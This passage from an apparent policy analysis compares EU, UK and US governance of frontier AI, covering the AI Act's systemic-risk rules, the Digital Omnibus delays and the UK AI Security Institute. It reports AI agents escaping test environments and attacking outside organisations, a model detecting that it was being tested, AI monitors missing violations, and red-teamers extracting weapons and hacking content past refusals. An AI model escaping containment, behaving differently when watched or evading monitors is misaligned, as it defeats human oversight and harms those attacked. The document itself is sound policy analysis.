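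### Systemic risk, from Article 51 to the Code of Practice

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. Article 51 determines which of these models carry systemic risk. The main criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since these are hard to measure, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

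A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and it may argue that the presumption should not apply. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's autonomy and number of users, and it presumes a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. These provisions partly answer the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger, but to use them the Commission needs staff who can evaluate models.

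The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include damage to fundamental rights, as long as it comes from the most capable models and can spread at scale. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which is not binding on its own, gives examples such as major accidents, interference with democratic processes and discriminatory content. It also lists risks identified by "international approaches", including help with biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the question of whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended, and MIRI's argument about extinction depends on it. But the recital never mentions extinction, and the worst case it describes is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, community or field of activity.

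The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, made this more concrete. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned repeatedly of catastrophe, chaired one of the working groups. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
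- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

It describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. The first draft, from November 2024, had also named large-scale discrimination as a risk. The final version mentions fundamental rights only among the broader types of risk that developers must consider when looking for other risks. In the rules on models, the existential-risk narrative therefore became more influential between 2023 and 2025, and the critical narrative less so.

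A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will evaluate its models and how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and releases the model only if that risk is below the level it set. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the underlying duties and show in another way that it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, while Meta refused.

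Oleart and Flores Moleón object that this turns a political question into paperwork, because a model counts as trustworthy once its maker has documented it well enough. They also argue that the arrangement lets large technology companies help write their own regulation. They rely on a close reading of the guidelines, the Act and the Code, which can show what the texts omit but not why. Their first objection is still persuasive, because each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office can challenge that level only if it can check the company's tests.

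### The competitiveness turn

In September 2024, weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators, and argued that this burden was holding back innovative companies. A year later he said the Commission should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

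The Commission had begun to retreat by then. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026.

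| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
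| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules for uses like hiring and the Commission's powers over model providers would have started on the same day. The delay also exempts more systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet the requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 under the 2024 text, even if their design doesn't change.

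Supporters of the delay mostly spoke of competitiveness and of Europe falling behind. Oleart and Flores Moleón note that the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan refers to an AI race with the United States and China. These arguments are closer to the race and development framings than to accelerationism. The EU also kept the high-risk requirements and added two bans, which an accelerationist such as Andreessen would be unlikely to support.

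### Missing standards or a change of priorities

According to Legal 500, the recitals of the Omnibus attribute the delay to the late arrival of harmonised standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Without standards, every manufacturer would have had to decide for itself what counts as sufficiently representative training data or adequate human oversight, and small companies would have struggled most. The rules on models did not have this problem because experts wrote the Code of Practice in under a year. The bans could also go ahead because companies don't need a technical standard to stop selling apps that undress people in photographs.

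The Act has set the date for the Commission's powers over model providers since 2024, and the Omnibus did not change it, so no one decided in 2026 to give catastrophic risk priority.

There is also evidence that late standards were not the only reason for the delay. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), the technology industry's trade association in Brussels, was asking for a 48-month transition before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. Lawmakers gave high-risk products 36 months and the listed uses 24. The Omnibus extended these periods to 48 and 40 months, so the industry has received most of what it originally wanted. But DIGITALEUROPE did name the availability of standards as one of its reasons, and because the standards were then late, its request looks sensible as well as self-interested.

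The withdrawal of the liability directive is harder to explain this way, because a rule about damages does not need technical standards. The Commission also had an alternative to postponement, since the Act allows it to write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Its proposal would have started the high-risk duties earlier if the standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers made those dates fixed. This gives companies certainty and rules out an automatic extension if the standards are late again, but the duties will wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished long before.

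Missing standards probably explain why the high-risk rules could not start smoothly in August 2026, and concern for competitiveness explains why the EU responded with a long, fixed delay. A likely reason that the high-risk rules and the rules for models had different outcomes is who bears the cost. The strictest model rules affect a handful of mostly American developers, whereas the high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state. The outcomes do not show that the existential-risk narrative defeated the critical one, because the companies had asked in their letter of July 2025 for a pause in both sets of rules, and people worried about extinction had no evident reason to want the rules on hiring tools postponed.

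Depending on standards was a political choice made in 2021. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying on them so heavily risks shifting regulatory power to private actors. Slow work in a committee dominated by industry can then delay protections against discrimination.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing, and order corrections. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

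The powers took effect during a crisis. In July OpenAI had revealed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk.

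Questions about the incidents followed in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. A month later, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the AI Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays another question, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

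In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

It would be difficult to decide whether the Act covers any such case, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to a model still under test. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging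 Face. Bloomberg's sources offer another theory, that the incidents may count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

The dispute goes back to the Act's origin in product law, which applies once someone offers a product for sale. This works well for lifts, but a model could escape human control in a laboratory months before its developer intends to sell it. On the existential-risk account, that is one of the most dangerous moments. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the EU has named loss of control as a risk, but the Act does not cover one of the places where it is most likely to occur.

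The incidents have changed what the Commission does more than what the law requires, and nobody has yet tightened the model rules in response. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that AI must remain "under human direction" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), though human oversight has been part of EU policy since the 2019 guidelines. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after President Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the scientific panel. The existential-risk narrative therefore has supporters inside the EU's advisory bodies, and its concerns are part of an office's daily work.

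Some campaigners think this is too little. Three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement, including fines and the removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computation a company has used.

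Enforcement of the new bans on sexual images started on 2 December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day about "nudification" apps on their services. It asked under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to 7% of its turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the model rules.

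### Whether the categories can be updated

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the Act for a subtle determinism. They argue that its fixed risk categories rest on the assumption that lawmakers can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same in every setting, whereas a system labelled low-risk can do harm when someone uses it in an unexpected way. They favour continuous monitoring, which would let a system's classification change as evidence arrives. Yadav, in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, also criticises the Act's "rigid categorisations".

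The Act lets regulators update some of its risk categories and act on risks outside them. The Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It can add a high-risk use by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and can change the 10^25 threshold the same way. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. National authorities can act against any AI system that presents a risk, whatever its category, and can require changes to a high-risk system even if it meets every requirement.

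Even so, the charge is partly right. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list, so covering a harm in a ninth area would require a new law. Changing the bans also requires legislation, which is why the two on sexual images had to go through the Omnibus. Monitoring and incident reports are compulsory mainly for systems that lawmakers already consider dangerous, so the authorities will hear least about systems whose dangers nobody foresaw. Monitoring matters even for correctly classified systems, as Amsterdam found when Smart Check's bias against women emerged only in the pilot.

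General-purpose models are the best evidence for Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument, since the 2021 categories did not cover them and the gap was clear within two years. Lawmakers could fix it quickly only because the Act was still a draft. Loss of control is a counterexample, because the experts who wrote the Code named it a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU had foreseen this kind of risk, but it is still unclear whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not yet released.

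## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its warnings about loss of control

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute often tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before their developers release them. The country has no law on these models, and the institute tests them before release only by agreement with the company. The institute grew out of a prime minister's interest in the risk of extinction, and no other country offers a clearer case of the existential-risk narrative leading to the creation of a state organisation. It has served three prime ministers from two parties, and none of them has given it the power to stop a release.

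### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. They wanted no new regulator and, at first, no new law, because they feared that early legislation would burden companies and soon become outdated. They mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, only as an example of a severe but unlikely risk that officials should monitor.

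Policy changed within months. In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. The government initially wanted it to help Britain build and adopt such models, but over the summer the taskforce became a safety research team with recruits from universities and AI companies. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to a Time magazine account, republished in Russian as ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), he asked them why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The companies agreed to give the government early access to their models, and Sunak invited them to a global summit on AI safety.

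A week before the summit, Sunak repeated the extinction warning in a speech, but said that people need not lose sleep over it and that the government would not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand. *Think Tanks Cautious on Rishi's AI Announcement* (2023), from the right-wing political website Guido Fawkes, collected the reactions of free-market think tanks. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs said that fearmongering could set fire to a young industry, while Matthew Feeney of the Centre for Policy Studies welcomed the promise not to rush. Even while warning of extinction, the government was reassuring people who thought regulation was the greater danger.

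*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a paper that the Government Office for Science prepared for the summit, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems. It added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, because an AI system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to cooperate on research, but accepted no binding duties. At the summit, Sunak turned his taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

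More than 100 organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, had called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. They objected that he had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI and given large technology companies too much influence. An algorithm could already cause people to lose their jobs, they wrote, or lead a lender to treat them unfairly because of their identity or postcode. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* notes that the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, was similarly criticised for a lack of inclusivity.

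The declaration did mention bias, privacy and human rights, so the organisers had not ignored present harms altogether. The objection is stronger against what followed, because the summit produced a permanent body for testing frontier models but nothing comparable for workers managed by algorithm.

Sunak also had motives that had little to do with the evidence on extinction. In GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group called existential risk a niche obsession of Silicon Valley, whose favour Sunak wanted. He thought Sunak saw AI as a quick way to build a legacy, but also that the issue "animated him personally". Ambition can explain why Sunak wanted a summit, but it explains less well why he chose the control of advanced AI as its subject, since a summit on investment would have pleased the industry more.

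### How the institute tests models

The government set out the institute's purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published during the summit. The institute would evaluate advanced models, conduct safety research, and share information with other governments and researchers. Ministers argued that only governments could run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge, and that they needed to understand the technology better before they could make good policy. They also said the institute was not a regulator.

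Much of the testing consists of trying to make a model do what its developer has forbidden. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 reprinted by The Indian Express, describes how four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a recipe. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said the institute shares such findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. His team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

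Other tests measure what a model can do once its safeguards are out of the way. In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the main results:

- Models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023.
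- The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.
- The time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

The safeguards had improved about 40-fold by that last measure, but the testers still bypassed them in every system they tried. The institute presented the report as evidence for decision makers and made no policy recommendations.

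The institute is large by the standards of its field. The New York Times report puts its staff at about 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its total government funding at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column, counts more than 100 technical staff and puts the annual budget at about £66 million. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year. Many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint, and strict non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say in public.

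None of this gives the institute a right to see a model. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. By September its access looked less secure. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the American government had tested them. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

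In October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that Britain had secured access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the American government and the companies that make them. Britain's main source of knowledge about the most dangerous models therefore depends on the goodwill of a few companies and a foreign government.

It is also hard to judge how much the testing changes what companies do. Time reported, according to ПульсХаб, that the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025 but rarely published the results or revealed whether developers had acted on them. Davies describes companies fixing faults, which is evidence that they sometimes do act, but a company that declined to fix a fault could still release the model.

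### A shared scientific report and similar institutes abroad

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which is meant to give governments a common account of the science. The governments at the summit asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the British institute provided its secretariat. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

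The report covers much more than extinction. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and includes bias, job losses, privacy and environmental damage. It records deep disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because of its severity. The report summarises evidence without recommending particular policies. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sent the first edition to a parliamentary committee in January 2025. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) discussed it alongside the government's new plan for AI and growth, and presented safety work as a way to earn the trust that growth required.

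Other governments copied the institute more readily than they copied British policy. The United States announced an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore and Canada followed in 2024. The New York Times report also lists institutes in Australia, China, France and India. Several of them joined a network to compare testing methods, and the AI Security Institute announced closer partnerships with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026.

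Governments can easily copy an institute of this kind because it commits them to little. It needs a budget and some good researchers, and a country can have one whether it regulates companies strictly or hardly at all. The number of institutes is therefore weak evidence that governments share the existential-risk narrative. Many governments probably created one more to gain expertise or take part in the meetings than because they feared a loss of control.

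### From safety to security

Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

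When Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the institute covers bias as well as catastrophic risk. This description fits the original plan but has been out of date since the institute was renamed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, was concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, leaving it without responsibility for harms to people and society. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* relays a sarcastic summary from The Register, a technology publication, that people could enjoy their racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected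 to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now warned that frontier models have security vulnerabilities, so the armed forces could make a country less safe by adopting them.

The government's announcement, carried by the defence industry association ADS in *UK AI Security Institute established*, presents the institute as a way to produce growth by raising public confidence in AI and increasing its use. The word "security" made the work easier to defend in 2025, when American leaders were treating "safety" as a pretext for regulation.

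Loss of control stayed within the remit. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, cited Bengio's report to Parliament as a warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute still lists risks from autonomous systems among its subjects, alongside cyber attacks, chemical and biological dangers, and criminal misuse. It has also kept some research on society, such as a test released in June 2026 of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The renaming therefore removed the critical narrative's concerns from the remit but kept those of the existential-risk narrative, under a title that defence and policing officials could accept.

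### The frontier AI bill that never came

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government was expected to announce an AI bill in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, but took it out at the last minute. GZERO Media quotes a technology leader who suspected that ministers "didn’t want to upset their growth narrative". Reiners's explanation was that each department can bring only so many bills in a session and AI was a lower priority.

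The growth explanation became more convincing in January 2025, when the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise Bletchley, wrote its 50 recommendations, which included zones for data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, and wider use of AI in public services. Much of this fits the development framing, because the state directs the investment. The race framing is just as clear in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* (Kyle, 2025), in which Kyle told his City of London audience that the countries able to use AI in their national interest would become the economic superpowers of the future.

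The government did not immediately abandon the promised law after the plan. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, points out that the government promised in its response to the plan to make the institute a statutory body. In March 2025, the minister Feryal Clark still described legislation on the most powerful systems as the government's ambition, in a parliamentary answer that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. When an MP asked her in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October.

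Supporters of a law saw the change as a broken promise, but for different reasons. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for an international ban on superintelligence and a British law to enforce it, with the institute as the regulator. Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, wanted the bill promised in the manifesto because of dangers to jobs, the environment, personal data and low-paid workers abroad. He blamed the government's closeness to American technology companies for the bill's disappearance. A single law on frontier companies could have won support from both existential-risk campaigners and left-wing critics of the industry, as the rules on general-purpose models did in Brussels.

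### Pressure for a law in 2026

A private member's bill in 2026 proposed prohibiting superintelligence. Such bills come from individual members instead of ministers and seldom pass unless the government makes time for them, and this one has not become law. In July, as Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in Parliament's magazine, *The House*, made the case for a ban to the new cabinet, arguing that even the developers might be unable to control such systems.

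Ministers preferred to keep legislation in reserve. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked outside organisations that summer, Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed the best way to protect the public. ITPro's *Reports* quotes him as warning against "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also pointed out that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. He seemed to imply that the government did not need to require what the companies were already doing.

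At the United Nations in September, Burnham acknowledged warnings of an existential risk and offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to control AI. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that British officials had threatened developers with legislation to get full visibility of their new models. But Burnham stayed out of an initiative on global rules that Norway and Finland led with the support of more than 20 countries. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought Burnham should have joined, and attributed his absence partly to wanting to stay close to Washington and so protect the institute's access to American models.

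That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee started from human rights, and the broad law it wanted would have covered many systems far less capable than frontier models. The government's next steps, in October, concerned cyber defence, testing and voluntary standards. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, and Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary". He had in mind a stronger Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities. Officials were also working out how to respond to incidents caused by AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

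On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute explained that the risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped that best practice would later inform technical standards.

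The government was more willing to fund work on AI risk than to legislate. In the run-up to the Budget, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic would support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These companies, whose models might help someone make a pathogen, would thus supply some of the tools for detecting one. The lab would depend on them in much the same way as the institute does.

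In November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade made the most detailed case for a statute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The MPs found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. They wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and tests, block releases and suspend services. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee also asked for whistleblower protections and a clear way for victims to obtain redress.

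### The letter of 29 November and the Manchester Compact

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November about companies using AI to build better AI. The government published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces the next, still more capable AI. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But if AI does more of each step, researchers may have too little time to measure a new model's abilities and develop safeguards before the next one arrives.

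The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' main judgement, which begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" and warns that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors thought full self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

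Some of their evidence concerned testing itself. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better during the test. The institute also used Astra to monitor another model. Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read the other model's written reasoning. Companies increasingly rely on AI monitors because people can't read everything the companies' agents do. At Anthropic, according to the same summary, people looked at only about 50 of some 100,000 records that an automated monitor had flagged.

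There were also substantial reasons for doubt. Inc. Russia reports that the directors said shortages of computing power and fresh training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their evidence on research automation came from the developers' own measurements. For example, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company had found no fully autonomous process for developing a new model. The letter is best read as a forecast by well-informed people with access to tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and it falls well short of MIRI's confidence that extinction is likely.

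Burnham took it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. He told them that the world was approaching a tipping point and that humans must always keep control over AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response. He would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

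- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only bill he promised to pass was the cyber security bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill puts duties on organisations that an AI agent might attack, such as hospitals and water companies, but not on the company that built the agent.

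Burnham was responding to a cyber attack as well as the letter. The attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he believed that the attackers had used AI tools. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, a review of press commentary, Tom Ough of UnHerd argues that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. In July, the Financial Times had considered AI largely peripheral for him. The institute could not make him care about loss of control by itself, but when the attack frightened the government, it had an explanation ready and officials whom the prime minister trusted.

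### Why there is still no statute

Britain passes three of the four tests for institutionalisation. Official texts state the narrative's claims, an organisation with staff and money acts on them, and that organisation has survived changes of prime minister and party. Britain fails the fourth test because it has no binding rule on frontier models. The pursuit of economic growth explains much of the lack of a rule in 2024 and 2025, when ministers treated AI mainly as an opportunity. It explains less of why a prime minister who had publicly accepted the danger still proposed no such rule in November 2026.

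The government's stated reason is that regulators should deal with AI at the point of use, which works for a hiring tool or a medical device. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the approach has merit because regulators know their own sectors, but that many lack the money, powers and technical expertise it requires. The approach has the same weakness as the EU's product law when it comes to loss of control, because a model can escape before anyone puts it to use. The AI Security Institute, which advises the government, has found that risks now emerge during development, and this finding is the best argument against the government's policy.

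Dependence on the United States probably matters more now. The leading developers are mostly American, and a company that disliked a British law could stop giving the government early access to its models or delay their release in Britain. A government that values early access has reason to avoid a quarrel, and Jones's explanation of the UN decision supports this reading. Yet the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed that this access was uncertain even without a law. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain could make transparency a condition of operating there. This would put pressure on any company that wants British customers, and on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But it could not force an American company to hand over a model used only in its California laboratories.

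The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the voluntary system as early as 2024. It argued that testing a model in isolation reveals little about the safety of the products that companies build with it, and that an institute without legal powers cannot insist on access or act on a bad result. It wanted testing to be part of a wider regulatory system with powers to compel companies to cooperate and to block unsafe releases. Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that researchers and companies speak more openly to an institute that cannot punish them. The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator would keep much of that openness, though companies might become more guarded if the AI Security Institute's findings could lead to a ban.

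Seeking international agreement lets the government respond to the warning without settling the question at home, but any agreement needs the consent of other countries. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after the letter. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The United States and China both belong to the G20. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

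## The United States under Biden, with catastrophic risk and civil rights in one order

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both biased hiring tools and models that might evade human control. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. This one, which lasted less than 15 months, used the same instruments to address the concerns of both the existential-risk and critical narratives, mainly reports, guidelines, tests and newly appointed officials.

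### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

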